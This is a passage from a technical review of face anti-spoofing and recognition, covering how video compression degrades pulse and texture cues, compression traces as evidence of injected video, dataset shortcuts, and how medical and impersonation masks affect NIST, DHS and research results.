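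If compression removes the signs of an artefact, attacks look genuine and APCER rises. Removing the signs of life instead makes genuine faces look like masks, which raises BPCER.

No single experiment ranks the cues by how well they survive compression, and much of the evidence comes from related tasks, especially the detection of deepfakes (digitally forged faces). Together, the results suggest that compression removes the pulse signal first, then fine texture and the finer screen and print patterns, and large movements last. Heart-rate errors grow even at settings where a viewer sees no damage. Texture becomes unreliable at slightly heavier compression. In *Why Do Facial Deepfake Detectors Fail?* (2023), the accuracy of a detector that relied on fine detail fell from 98% on raw video to 61.2% after H.264 compression at a setting of 23, a level that would hardly affect an activity recogniser.

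Movement cues survive more compression. *Face Forgery Detection Based on Facial Region Displacement Trajectory Series* (2022) describes a detector that follows how different parts of the face move, which in theory compression should not affect. The detector still did very well at a compression setting of 23. At the heavier setting of 40, it fell below some detectors that look only at single images, because the software misplaced the facial landmarks and could no longer track points reliably in the blurred video.

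One result seems to contradict this order. A pulse-based system in *Identifying Rhythmic Patterns for Face Forgery Detection and Categorization* (2022) sorted videos by type of forgery with 92.34% accuracy under light compression and 55.37% under heavy compression. But sorting forgeries doesn't require an accurate pulse, because any rhythm that differs between forgery methods is enough, including one that the forgery software introduces.

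### How a camera picks up a pulse

Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the small vessels of the face. The blood absorbs light, so the skin darkens very slightly. The change is strongest in the camera's green channel. Haemoglobin absorbs green light better than red, and green light penetrates deeper into the skin than blue, according to *Spatial analysis of photoplethysmography in cutaneous squamous cell carcinoma*.

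Camera noise hides the pulse in any single pixel, so the software averages all the skin pixels in each frame. The pulse changes these pixels together and survives the averaging, while the noise differs from pixel to pixel and mostly cancels out. Averaging N independent pixels divides the noise by √N. Suppose the pulse alters brightness by half a level on the usual 256-level scale, and the noise in each pixel is typically 2 levels. Averaging 10,000 pixels reduces the noise to 0.02 levels, so the pulse goes from a quarter of the size of the noise to 25 times its size.

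This leaves one number per frame for each colour channel. Lighting and head movement also affect these numbers, but they change the three colours in different proportions than blood does, so the software can combine the channels to suppress their effects. A filter then removes changes too slow or too fast to be a heartbeat. *Deep Pulse-Signal Magnification for remote heart rate estimation in compressed videos* (Comas, Ruiz and Sukno, 2024) keeps frequencies from 0.66 to 3 cycles per second, or about 40 to 180 beats per minute (bpm). Finally, the software takes the strongest remaining frequency as the heart rate, so a peak at 1.2 cycles per second means 72 bpm.

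A mask should show no pulse because it blocks light from reaching the skin and returning to the camera. But heart-rate software will usually report a rate for a mask anyway, since even noise has a strongest frequency. To decide whether that frequency is a real pulse, a spoof detector can check whether it stands out clearly from the others, whether the forehead and cheeks share the same rhythm, and whether the wall behind the person shows it too. A rhythm that also appears on the wall probably comes from the lighting or the camera.

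Yu, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer to make that decision in *TransRPPG*, an early mask detector of this kind. Their software marks six regions on the forehead and cheeks and computes the average colour of every combination of them, 63 in all, in each of the 300 frames of a ten-second clip. It does the same for four background regions, which have 15 combinations. The transformer compares the two sets of signals and labels the clip as a genuine face or a mask. It never receives a picture of the face, so a realistic surface should not make a mask harder to detect.

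Yu and colleagues tested TransRPPG on two sets of videos of hard resin masks, with 17 and 12 people. On the combined set, at the threshold where 1% of masks passed, TransRPPG rejected 22% of genuine faces, while the best of three appearance-based detectors rejected 64%. TransRPPG's advantage came from the more realistic masks. On the set with cruder masks, it rejected 14% of genuine faces, while the same appearance-based detector rejected 4%.

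A pulse also takes time to measure, and TransRPPG's AUC fell below 90% on clips shorter than five seconds. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine sample. Guessing gives 50%.) When Yu and colleagues trained TransRPPG on the set with cruder masks and tested it on the other set, it rejected 48% of genuine faces at the 1% threshold, while an earlier pulse-based method with hand-designed features rejected 20%. These error rates are poor for a bank, and the researchers did not test how compression affects them.

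### Why compression erases the pulse

In the example above, the pulse changed brightness by half a level. Over a square of 4 by 4 pixels, that produces an average-level coefficient of 2 in H.264's transform. At QP 22 the quantisation step is 8, so the encoder computes 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 and rounds it to 0. The decoder then repeats the skin from an earlier frame without the change. With plain rounding, a pulse of this size would survive only below QP 16. Averaging can't recover the pulse, because the encoder makes the same rounding error in square after square. But noise occasionally pushes a coefficient over the rounding threshold, so a trace of the pulse can remain.

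Encoders usually also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, which leaves fewer colour samples to average. The supplement to *A Study of Resolution-Aware Video Compression for Remote Photoplethysmography* reports that these losses together make the three colour channels nearly identical. One of the five methods in that study found no valid heart rate in about 4% of sequences. The other four had no such failures, but strong compression made their estimates less accurate. A tester therefore can't take a returned heart rate as proof that the pulse survived compression.

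McDuff, Blackford and Estepp (2017), in *The Impact of Video Compression on Remote Cardiac Pulse Measurement*, compressed raw video of 25 people and measured how the heart-rate error changed. With H.264, the average error for people sitting still rose from 1.8 bpm on raw video to 2.3 at CRF 12, 4.4 at CRF 24 and 9.9 at CRF 36. Video meant for viewing typically uses CRF 18 to 28. When participants turned their heads once a second, the error rose from 1.2 bpm on raw video to 4.0 at CRF 1, the lightest compression tested. Identity checks that ask people to turn their heads therefore make the pulse harder to measure.

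Newer methods based on neural networks are more accurate, but Comas and colleagues found that they can be fragile too. They trained a network on one dataset, UCLA-rPPG, and tested it both on other videos from that set and on a different set, UBFC-rPPG. At each level they compressed the training and test videos equally with H.264. The table gives the average error in bpm:

| CRF | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on a different dataset |
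|---|---|---|
| 0 (uncompressed) | 1.02 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 3.14 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 4.57 |
| 15 | 1.26 | 6.75 |
| 20 | 1.94 | 12.82 |
| 25 | 2.98 | 14.44 |

The figures in the second column rise far more steeply than those in the first, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the first column comes from ten-second windows and the second from whole videos. The second column is also the better guide for an identity service, whose customers use cameras and lighting that the training data did not include. A vendor's test on held-out clips from its own recordings would resemble the test in the first column.

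### Recovering the pulse

As a remedy, Comas and colleagues propose a second network that magnifies the pulse before the first one measures it. They train the measuring network on uncompressed video and freeze it. They then train the magnifying network to alter compressed video so that the frozen network measures the pulse correctly. The training doesn't reward natural-looking video, and the altered faces flush green and magenta in time with the heart. With this addition, errors stayed close to the uncompressed level up to CRF 20, even on the different dataset. At CRF 25 they rose considerably but remained lower than without the second network.

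The gain fits Pourreza and colleagues' finding that enhancement trained to restore pixels hurt activity recognition. On MAHNOB-HCI, a compressed dataset, magnification had an error of 2.40 beats per minute, compared with 4.03 for an earlier system that tried to restore the whole video.

The method still failed on unfamiliar footage that was very strongly compressed. The videos in another dataset, COHFACE, run at only 0.25 megabits per second. A version trained on UCLA-rPPG at the same bitrate had an error of about 10 bpm on COHFACE, and its estimates did not correlate with the true heart rates. After further training on COHFACE, the error on other people in the set was only 0.70 bpm. So the compressed videos contained usable information about the pulse, but the network could extract it only after training on similar footage.

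In *Combating the Impact of Video Compression on Non-Contact Vital Sign Measurement*, Nowara and McDuff likewise found that training on compressed video reduced heart-rate errors by up to 6 bpm. But in Comas's table, matching the compression level did not prevent large errors on the different dataset.

There is no evidence that any of these repairs helps spoof detection. Comas and colleagues trained the magnifier only on real faces, which all have a pulse. It might amplify noise on a mask into something that looks like a pulse, in which case it would lower BPCER and raise APCER. A vendor who uses magnification should show results on masks at the same bitrate.

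### Differences between codecs

The type of codec matters as well as the strength of compression. Ben Ahmed (2026), in *Spatial Artifact Coherence Determines Codec Robustness in Patch-Based rPPG*, ran 13 pulse-detection algorithms on videos of 280 people from three datasets. The videos came in 11 versions: one without added compression and ten with reduced colour resolution, JPEG, H.264, H.265 or MPEG-4. (MPEG-4 here means the older codec that H.264 replaced.)

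Some of the algorithms average the whole face. Others measure several patches of skin separately and extract the pattern that the patches share most strongly, which works if that pattern is the pulse. Ben Ahmed measured how closely the green signals in four patches varied together (0 means independently, 1 means identically). The averages were 0.48 to 0.59 for MPEG-4 and 0.10 to 0.18 for the other versions. MPEG-4 seems to add a disturbance that all the patches share, so the patch-based algorithms can extract it instead of the pulse. These algorithms beat CHROM, a standard whole-face method, in 84% to 90% of comparisons on the other versions but in only 61% on MPEG-4.

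Beating CHROM doesn't make an algorithm usable. With MPEG-4 at 85 kilobits per second, CHROM's error was 21.80 bpm on one dataset and 27.47 on another, and the best patch-based algorithm did no better on either. Ben Ahmed also compared the shape of the recovered pulse wave with one from a contact sensor, on one dataset of 40 people. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match:

| Version | CHROM | Best patch-based algorithm |
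|---|---|---|
| No added compression | 0.237 | 0.300 |
| H.264, every frame self-contained | 0.167 | 0.245 |
| H.264, GOP of 15 | 0.044 | 0.100 |
| H.265, GOP of 15 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| MPEG-4, 85 kb/s | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| MPEG-4, 500 kb/s | 0.004 | 0.015 |

Ben Ahmed singles out MPEG-4 for destroying the waveform, but H.265 with a GOP of 15 did about as much damage. Copying between frames appears to be a large part of the problem, because H.264 preserved much more of the waveform when every frame was self-contained. However, Otani and colleagues found that activity recognition did worse with self-contained frames. An operator who runs spoof detection and activity recognition on one stream can't assume that one GOP setting will suit both.

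The proposed explanation, that MPEG-4's grid of 16-by-16-pixel blocks lines up the errors across the face, can't be complete, because H.264 also starts from blocks of that size and did not show the effect. The test also ran MPEG-4 at fixed bitrates and the newer codecs at fixed quality, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the codec from that of the setting. The claim that the waveform is lost whatever the algorithm is too broad, because all the algorithms tested were hand-designed. Comas's trained network recovered accurate heart rates from COHFACE, which uses MPEG-4 at 250 kilobits per second.

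Ben Ahmed measured heart rates on real faces and tested no masks. The shared disturbance is a concern for spoof detection because a detector may treat matching signals from the forehead and cheeks as a sign of life. A codec that makes all the patches vary together could produce matching signals on a mask.

*Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection* (Speth, Vance and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can also fake a pulse signal, even on a 3D-printed mask. A detected pulse should therefore never be enough to clear a face that other cues mark as suspicious. A missing pulse is useful evidence of a mask only if the video is good enough to show a real pulse. Below that quality, the pulse component should return "cannot tell" and leave the decision to the other cues.

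### Compression traces as evidence of injection

Compression also leaves traces that a defender can look for. *Towards secure authentication* (Husseini and Dugelay, 2025), from the French research institute EURECOM, considers an attacker who takes real footage of the victim, for instance from social media, and feeds it into an identity check through a virtual camera. The paper calls this a digital replay attack, though the standards' term is injection. The footage shows a real face with real skin, so a search for signs of forgery finds nothing, but the footage has almost certainly been compressed. If the app takes uncompressed frames straight from the phone's camera, traces of compression suggest that the frames came from somewhere else.

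The idea was tested by training a standard image classifier to tell compressed from uncompressed 224 by 224 pixel patches, using four common codecs at their default settings. On 30 videos from a separate dataset, its AUC was 0.979 for H.264 and 0.965 for MPEG-4, which was not used in training. Performance depended on compression strength. The AUC was 0.498 at QP 1, no better than guessing, but 0.948 at QP 20, where the picture still looks nearly perfect.

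False alarms are a problem at the threshold Husseini and Dugelay used. If the test contained equal numbers of compressed and clean patches, the published precision and recall imply that the classifier flagged about 15% of the clean ones. A service that judged each session by one patch would turn away roughly one genuine customer in seven. Combining many patches and frames should help, unless the errors come from the scene or the camera, in which case most patches in a session would be misclassified. Husseini and Dugelay also tested on general scenes instead of selfies and ran no real injection attacks.

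The method fails completely when genuine video is also compressed before it arrives, as in most video calls and any app that encodes a clip before uploading it, because every customer's video then shows the traces. A server could instead look for signs of double compression, since injected footage should have been through a codec once more than genuine footage. But most methods for detecting double compression work only with particular codecs or settings, and a genuine customer's video may also go through a second encoder on its way to the server.

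Even with raw frames, a check for compression traces can miss spoofed sessions and flag genuine ones. Barely compressed footage contains few traces, so their absence is weak evidence that a session is genuine. Phones also sharpen and smooth pictures before an app receives them, and a classifier could mistake the effects for compression. Husseini and Dugelay think the ideal solution is for the camera hardware to sign the picture cryptographically, but this would require phone makers, operating-system developers and identity services to cooperate, which they have not yet done.

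### Keeping the codec out of the test

The EURECOM result also reveals a risk in building datasets for spoof detection. If an ordinary classifier can recognise compression from one small patch, a spoof detector can accidentally be trained to do the same. Suppose a laboratory records genuine faces at high quality and gets attack videos from a partner who compresses them more heavily. A detector trained on both can score very well by learning which clips were more compressed. It would then accept a mask filmed in high quality and reject a genuine customer on a slow connection.

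To prevent this, testers should record genuine faces and attacks with the same cameras, without compression if possible, and encode both the same way. Applying the same encoder at the end is not enough if one group was compressed earlier, because traces of the first compression can survive the second. In replay attacks, the footage on the attacker's screen will often have been compressed before. Traces of that compression are real evidence of an attack, but the test should also include high-quality replay footage to show whether the detector depends on them.

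Two further checks can reveal whether a detector relies on a shortcut. The first is to swap the compression settings, so that genuine clips get the compression that attack clips had in training, and attack clips get the compression that genuine clips had. If many decisions change with the settings, the detector has probably learned to recognize the compression. The second is to train a simple classifier only on patches of background. If it can separate genuine clips from attacks, the dataset leaks information about how it was made. Detectors that use the background by design, such as TransRPPG, can use that information directly.

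Results should then give both error rates at every bitrate, with the decision threshold fixed in advance. Iris scanning shows why. Albano, Battaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards compression-aware iris presentation attack detection*, trained detectors on original images and tested them on JPEG versions of decreasing quality. These are the results for their better detector on a set of textured contact lenses, which give the eye a false iris pattern:

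| JPEG quality | APCER | BPCER |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.42% | 0.00% |
| 75 | 7.12% | 0.31% |
| 50 | 7.74% | 0.23% |
| 25 | 14.95% | 0.00% |
| 10 | 39.58% | 0.00% |

At the lowest quality, attacks were six times as likely to pass as they were with the original images, while the detector never rejected more than 0.31% of genuine eyes. A service that watched only for complaints from rejected customers would probably miss the problem. On another set of textured lenses, however, both error rates rose from zero to around 30% at the lowest quality. These figures come from still images of eyes, so they can't predict a face system's error rates, but they show that both error rates need measuring each time.

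Further training on compressed images improved detection, but the drawbacks varied between sets. At the lowest quality, it cut APCER from 39.58% to 26.94% on the set in the table and restored nearly perfect performance on the other set of lenses. On a third set, which included printed irises, APCER fell from 27.73% to 11.85%, but BPCER rose from 8.22% to 24.19%. BPCER also rose on that set's uncompressed images, from 11.41% to 28.04%, so more genuine customers with good cameras would be rejected too.

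As with activity recognition, the tester should re-encode the same face clips at the bitrates that customers' phones and networks produce. The NIST test covered only compression ratios of 30:1 to 50:1. Testing a system that uses pulse detection also requires clips as long as those customers will provide, some with head movement, and a control with no pulse, such as a mannequin. If the software reports a convincing pulse for the mannequin, the signal is coming from the lighting, the camera or the codec. For example, at 30 frames a second with a GOP of 15, a self-contained frame arrives twice a second, and any flicker it causes would look like a heart rate of 120 bpm.

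If error rates become unacceptable below some bitrate, the service can ask customers whose video falls below it to try again on a better connection, or send them to a human check. Analysing the video on the phone before encoding would preserve more evidence of spoofing, but the check would then run on a device the attacker may control.

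## Recognising and checking faces behind ordinary masks

A customer whose video is too compressed can try again on a better connection, but a customer wearing a medical mask has the same covered face on every attempt. The check can fail in three ways. The camera software may not detect a face, so it takes no usable picture. The matcher may score the masked face as too different from the stored picture, which is a false non-match. Or the spoof detector may reject a genuine customer because of the mask. A vendor's figure for "accuracy with masks" often covers only the matcher.

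### What NIST measured in 2020

The largest tests of matching date from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic and are now mainly of historical interest. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 algorithms submitted to NIST before the pandemic. They compared about 1 million portraits from immigration applications with 5.2 million webcam pictures from US border crossings. They digitally added a plain mask to each webcam picture but left the portraits uncovered, as when a masked traveller is checked against a passport photo. They set the match threshold to allow 1 false match in 100,000 comparisons between different people without masks.

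Every algorithm made more errors with masks, but by very different amounts. These are the false non-match rates of the algorithm that coped best and of another that also did well on bare faces:

| Drawn mask | Best with masks | Another algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Wide, light blue, below the nose | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| Wide, light blue, over the nose | 2.4% | 27.0% |
| Wide, light blue, almost to the eyes | 4.6% | 37.4% |
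| Round, light blue, over the nose | 1.4% | 17.5% |
| Wide, black, over the nose | 2.5% | 30.8% |

With an ordinary mask over the nose, one product fails 24 travellers in 1,000 and the other fails 270. A buyer who looked only at the first row, where the two products are nearly equal, would miss this difference.

For the median algorithm, a mask worn below the nose multiplied the error rate by about 10, one over the nose by 25, and one reaching almost to the eyes by 36. Wide masks caused about twice as many false non-matches as round ones, which cover less of the face. Most algorithms also did worse with black masks than with light blue ones, which Ngan and colleagues could not explain.

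Four months later, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, extended the results to 152 algorithms, 65 of them submitted since the pandemic began. The median error rate with masks was about 25% lower among the newer algorithms, and a few developers had cut theirs by up to a factor of 10. The best algorithms now failed on 2.4% to 5% of masked faces, about the same as the best software's error rate on bare faces in mid-2017. Wide masks still caused about 1.5 times as many errors as round ones. Many algorithms did worse with red and black masks than with white and light blue ones.

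The second study also found that false matches usually became slightly rarer when only the new picture showed a mask. But when the stored picture showed one too, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold, probably because the masks themselves look alike. A false match rate of 1 in 100,000 would then rise to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. An airport would have this problem if it photographed masked passengers at check-in and matched them again at the gate. It could store an uncovered picture or set a stricter threshold for pairs of masked pictures.

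### What drawn masks leave out

NIST drew its masks onto existing photographs, so the study could not measure how often a camera fails to capture a masked face. The matching software still had to find the face in each photograph, and some algorithms failed on nearly all of them. A real dark mask can make the camera brighten the whole picture until the skin around the eyes is overexposed, and a white one can make it darken the picture until that skin is underexposed. The drawn masks also had no patterns and fitted each face more closely than a mass-produced mask would. The travellers were mostly looking at the camera, so the results are weak evidence of how the algorithms would perform on surveillance footage.

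The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested whole systems on volunteers in real masks, under conditions resembling an airport. In 2020 the median system identified about 77% of masked volunteers and the best identified 96%, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*. In the 2021 test, systems identified an average of 95% of people without masks and 86% of people with them, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022). Three quarters of all errors in that test, with and without masks, came from taking the photo, so testing the matcher alone would have missed most of them.

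Accuracy also varied by race. AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021) reports that in 2020 the best systems identified at least 95% of masked white volunteers but fewer than 95% of masked Black volunteers. Both image capture and matching contributed to the gap. The test facility's technical director pointed to the strong contrast between a bright white mask and darker skin, which can disrupt face detection. In NIST's drawn images, however, dark masks tended to cause more trouble, so an operator can't solve the problem by handing out masks of one colour.

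A site can copy the design of a photo collection that DHS (2020) made alongside its test. Each of the 582 volunteers posed for two devices without a mask, in three standard masks and in their own mask. Comparing the same people across all five conditions separates the effect of the mask from differences between people. The site should also count attempts that produced no picture.

### Matching in 2025 and 2026

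NIST has continued its mask test, which has been called FRTE Face Mask Effects since July 2023. Neurotechnology, one of the vendors tested, reports 263 submissions on its page *FRTE Face Masks Effects*. Readers can check a particular commercial product in NIST's own results, but recent papers on research models are more useful for showing which repairs help.

The simplest fix is to include masked faces in the training data. In *Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this for airport security checks, using 100,000 pairs of masked faces and a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000. When 15% of the training faces had masks, a medium-sized network's accuracy on masked faces rose from 72.6% to 84.8%, while its accuracy on bare faces fell by only 0.15 points. The best model reached 90.1% on masked faces and 99.1% on bare ones.

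Even that model failed on about a tenth of masked pairs, at a threshold ten times looser than NIST's. The pictures differ too much for a direct comparison with the 2020 algorithms, but masks remain a problem for some current models. Searching a database is harder still. The model that did best at naming a masked person from 10,000 stored faces was right 91.4% of the time, falling to 83.7% with 100,000 stored faces. Zhang and colleagues do not state whether the masks were real or drawn, and they had not yet tested on pictures from actual airport checks.

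Another approach relies on the area around the eyes, which a medical mask leaves visible. The second NIST study sketches a design that stores separate sets of features for the whole face and the eye region. The software compares whole faces when neither picture shows a mask, and eye regions otherwise. The study gives no test results for this design. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 recogniser that crops the face and is trained to focus on the eyes.

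*MGFace* (Che, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method that doesn't require retraining the recogniser. A small added classifier checks whether the person is wearing a mask. If so, the system picks the 100 stored faces most similar overall, then re-ranks them by comparing only the upper half of the face. With FaceNet, an older recogniser, the right person came first for 70.2% of masked faces, up from 59.5%. The figure for bare faces stayed at 95.6%.

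That recogniser's headline figure of 82.9% is the average of the masked and unmasked results, so it greatly overstates performance on masked faces. The masks were also drawn by software. Re-ranking can't help if the right person isn't among the first 100 candidates, and the method depends on detecting the mask first. The mask classifier was right for 95% to 98% of the test images, but masks printed with a nose and lips can confuse classifiers built for surgical masks, according to *Inclusive Review on Advances in Masked Human Face Recognition Technologies* (2025).

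### Genuine users rejected as spoofs

Some spoof detectors may reject masks by design, since the 2023 NIST test counted protective masks as evasion. In *Real Masks and Spoof Faces* (2021), Fang, Damer and colleagues studied spoof detection when masks are allowed. Each of 47 people recorded nine videos at home, six of them in a mask. The researchers then made 12,690 attack videos from printed photos and tablet screens. Some showed the victim's bare face and others the victim in a mask. For a third group, the researchers placed a real mask over a picture of the bare face, so part of what the camera filmed was genuine.

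They trained seven spoof detectors without any masked faces, then trained them again with masked users and all the attack types included. Each time, they set the threshold to reject 10% of genuine videos from a separate group of people. The table shows how error rates on the test videos changed from the first training to the second, in per cent:

| Detector | Unmasked users rejected | Masked users rejected | Replays of masked victims accepted | Printed photos under a real mask accepted |
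|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBP (hand-designed texture features) | 1.8 → 26.3 | 4.4 → 11.4 | 67.8 → 34.4 | 71.9 → 36.8 |
| Inception, adapted from general image recognition | 19.3 → 1.8 | 84.2 → 7.0 | 5.8 → 52.2 | 2.9 → 11.7 |
| CPqD (LBP combined with Inception) | 7.0 → 3.5 | 47.4 → 7.9 | 11.2 → 44.5 | 15.8 → 16.4 |
| FASNet, adapted from general image recognition | 12.3 → 1.8 | 56.1 → 17.5 | 12.2 → 28.1 | 2.9 → 5.9 |
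| Inception, trained from scratch | 7.0 → 8.8 | 48.3 → 18.4 | 0.3 → 5.2 | 1.8 → 2.3 |
| FASNet, trained from scratch | 7.0 → 14.0 | 29.8 → 29.8 | 4.6 → 2.9 | 15.2 → 9.4 |
| DeepPixBis (scores small patches of the face) | 19.3 → 29.8 | 29.0 → 24.6 | 4.1 → 1.9 | 5.9 → 1.8 |

When trained without masked faces, the median detector rejected 47% of masked users and 7% of unmasked ones. LBP accepted about 70% of the masked attacks, so it seems to be the exception only because it rejected very little.

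Training with masks brought the median rejection rate for masked users down to 17.5%, but some of that improvement weakened security. The adapted Inception network's rejection rate for masked users fell from 84% to 7%, while its acceptance rate for replays of masked victims rose from 6% to 52%. The new threshold had to accept 90% of a group that now included masked users, and it apparently accepted many attacks too. The Inception network trained from scratch showed a clearer gain, because its rejection rate for masked users fell by 30 percentage points while it still caught about 95% of those replays.

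These rates are rough because there were so few genuine test videos that one unmasked video changes a rejection rate by almost 2 points. Detectors trained on three older public datasets did even worse, rejecting between 20% and 100% of masked users. But many of them also rejected most of the unmasked users, so the errors probably came from unfamiliar cameras and rooms as well as masks.

A third round of training included masked faces but left out attacks that put a real mask over a fake face. DeepPixBis then accepted 6.4% of replays under a real mask, compared with 0.9% when it had trained on such attacks. It rejected 24.6% of masked users both times, so a more lenient threshold for masked users can't explain the difference. A vendor's claim to have trained on masks is therefore incomplete unless it covers real masks on fake faces.

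Fang and colleagues also ran three face matchers at a fairly loose threshold of 1 false match in 100. The matchers recognised these shares of genuine users against an unmasked reference picture:

| Matcher | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 100% | 96.6% |
| VGGFace2 | 100% | 94.2% |
| SphereFace | 75.9% | 20.0% |

The better matchers also recognised most of the fakes, because a photograph of the victim looks like the victim. With the threshold set on unmasked faces, ArcFace matched 82% of attacks that showed a masked victim and 97% of those with a real mask over the picture. Almost every real-mask attack that got past the spoof detector would therefore get past ArcFace too.

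### Repairs for spoof detection

Fang, Boutros and colleagues (2021) followed up with *Partial Attack Supervision and Regional Weighted Inference*, which aimed to make detectors handle the covered and uncovered parts of a face differently. DeepPixBis divides the picture into a 14 by 14 grid and scores each patch from 0 (fake) to 1 (genuine). In ordinary training, every patch of an attack is labelled "fake", even where the camera filmed a real mask. The first change was to label those patches as genuine, so that the network doesn't learn to treat real fabric as a sign of an attack.

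The second change affects only the final decision. The system gives a weight of 0.6 to the eye region, 0.1 to the mask and 0.3 to everything else, instead of averaging all the patches equally. Suppose the three regions are the same size and score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 on a photograph with a real mask over it. The plain average is 0.47, which is close to undecided. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.30, which points more clearly to an attack.

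With a threshold chosen on unmasked faces, the unmodified DeepPixBis rejected 64% of masked users. The new weights alone reduced this to 41%, and both changes together to 30%, while the system still accepted fewer than 2% of attacks of any type. But rejections of unmasked users fell by about as much, from 63% to 26%, so the changes seem to have corrected a badly placed threshold as much as a problem with masks.

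When the threshold was chosen on masked and unmasked faces together, the benefit almost disappeared, with the average of APCER and BPCER falling only from 13.13% to 12.99%. This 0.14-point drop is far smaller than the gap between the two papers' results for the unmodified DeepPixBis, which rejected 24.6% of masked users in one and 31.6% in the other under the same test rules.

A different network, MixFaceNet, with both changes had the best average, 8.51%, and rejected only 4.4% of masked users. But it accepted 17.5% of replays under a real mask, while the unmodified DeepPixBis accepted 0.3%. A bank would probably prefer DeepPixBis despite its worse average. Labelling and weighting regions are sensible ideas, but these results don't show that they solve the problem.

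### What an operator can do

An operator can ask people to uncover their faces, offer another way to prove identity, or keep using the face check and accept more errors. It helps to know first which component causes the errors. Suppose 1,000 genuine masked users go through a spoof detector that rejects 18% of them and then a matcher that fails on 2.4% of the rest, rates taken from the better results above. The detector rejects 180 people and the matcher rejects about 20 of the remaining 820, so a better matcher would barely help. A second attempt would also barely help if the algorithm fails on masks systematically.

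**Asking people to remove their masks** restores the conditions under which the vendor probably tested the product. It takes most people a few seconds, but it leaves someone with a weak immune system unprotected in a queue or clinic. A woman who wears a face veil for religious reasons may find it unacceptable to uncover in front of strangers or male staff. A staffed site can offer a private room and a female officer. A phone app can let users take the picture in private, but the picture may then go to a server where employees can look at it, so the service should tell users who will see it and how long it will be kept.

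Lowering a medical mask below the nose for the photo is a useful compromise. In the second NIST study, the median newer algorithm made about 20 times as many errors with a mask over the nose as with no mask, but only 6 times as many with the mask below the nose. The wearer loses some protection, and this compromise may not help people who cover their faces for religious reasons. NIST did not test whether lowering the mask also helps spoof detection.

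**Falling back to another factor** lets people keep their faces covered. Staff can inspect a document, or the service can use a fingerprint or an iris scan, which needs only the eyes to be visible. These checks take extra time and often require earlier enrolment, and people who cover their faces every day will face the delay every time. The fallback also has to be about as hard to cheat as the face check, because an attacker can put on a mask just to reach it. For example, if a bank accepts a code sent by text message in place of the face check, an attacker can wear a mask to get the weaker check.

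**Accepting a higher error rate** requires the least work from the operator but leaves masked users with more rejections and delays. The DHS results suggest that Black users could be affected disproportionately. Loosening the thresholds would reduce these problems but weaken security. There is little room to loosen the matching threshold, since masks reduced false matches by less than half in most cases. Loosening the spoof threshold for masked faces is riskier, because any attacker can get the looser threshold by putting a mask over the picture.

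Border gates and other staffed sites should probably ask people to lower their masks and offer an equally secure alternative to anyone who declines, without demanding a medical or religious reason. A remote bank should use the alternative without first asking for the mask to be lowered, unless its vendor can provide both APCER and BPCER from tests with real masks, including real masks on fake faces. Accepting more errors makes sense mainly where a mistake does little harm and someone nearby can correct it, as at an office door with a receptionist.

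Under any of these policies, the operator should log whether capture, spoof detection or matching ended each failed session. Capture failures are the easiest to overlook because they may leave no picture. Comparing the number of people who started a check with the number of pictures taken would reveal them.

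## Testing spoof detectors against masks that show another face

Some masks replace the whole face with someone else's, unlike a medical mask, which hides only part of a genuine customer's face. People can wear them to impersonate someone or to avoid being recognized. The best spoof detectors now catch most familiar kinds of mask, but it is much harder to establish how well they catch a new kind. Many published tests also include too few masks to support a claim of near-perfect detection.

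### Cues in four kinds of mask

A paper mask is a printed photograph worn over the face, sometimes with holes for the eyes. It is nearly flat, so it leaves the same texture and movement cues as any other printed photograph. If the mask has eye holes, blinking is weak evidence that the face is real, because the wearer's own eyes show through.

A rigid mask of resin or plastic has the shape of a real head, so depth is less useful for detecting it. But its surface stays still when the wearer talks or smiles, and it often has visible edges around the eyes. A silicone mask bends with the wearer's face and can look like skin in a photograph, so a detector has to rely on how the surface reflects light, missing colour variation, and the fit around the eyes and mouth.

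Printed fabric stretches over the wearer's nose and cheeks, which gives it real depth and some real movement. Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) report in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* that the stretching also blurs and distorts the printed face and removes fine texture. Because compression removes fine texture early, low bitrates should make silicone and fabric masks especially hard to detect, though neither NIST nor Manasa and colleagues varied the compression to check.

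### The 2023 NIST test

NIST's 2023 test is still the most useful public comparison because Ngan and colleagues ran 82 algorithms from 45 developers on the same attacks. All the algorithms were passive, meaning they judge the picture without asking the user to do anything. All 82 checked for impersonation, and 27 also checked for evasion. The test used about 21,000 genuine presentations and 20,000 attacks of nine types, mostly as still images. NIST described only the attack types that several developers detected well and identified the others by number.

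The table gives the percentage of attack images missed at the threshold where an algorithm rejects 1% of genuine images. "Best" is the lowest figure for any single algorithm, and "combined" is the figure when the scores of four strong algorithms are added together.

| Attack type | Impersonation, best | Impersonation, combined | Evasion, best | Evasion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicone mask | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
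| Photo or screen | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Photo or screen, edges out of view | 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Protective mask | not tested | not tested | 0 | 0 |
| Type 1 | 7 | 0.4 | 13 | 6.2 |
| Type 2 | not tested | not tested | 12 | 1 |
| Type 4 | 13 | 10 | 62 | 26 |
| Type 5 | not tested | not tested | 0 | 4 |
| Type 7 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Type 9 | not tested | not tested | 5.2 | 0.3 |

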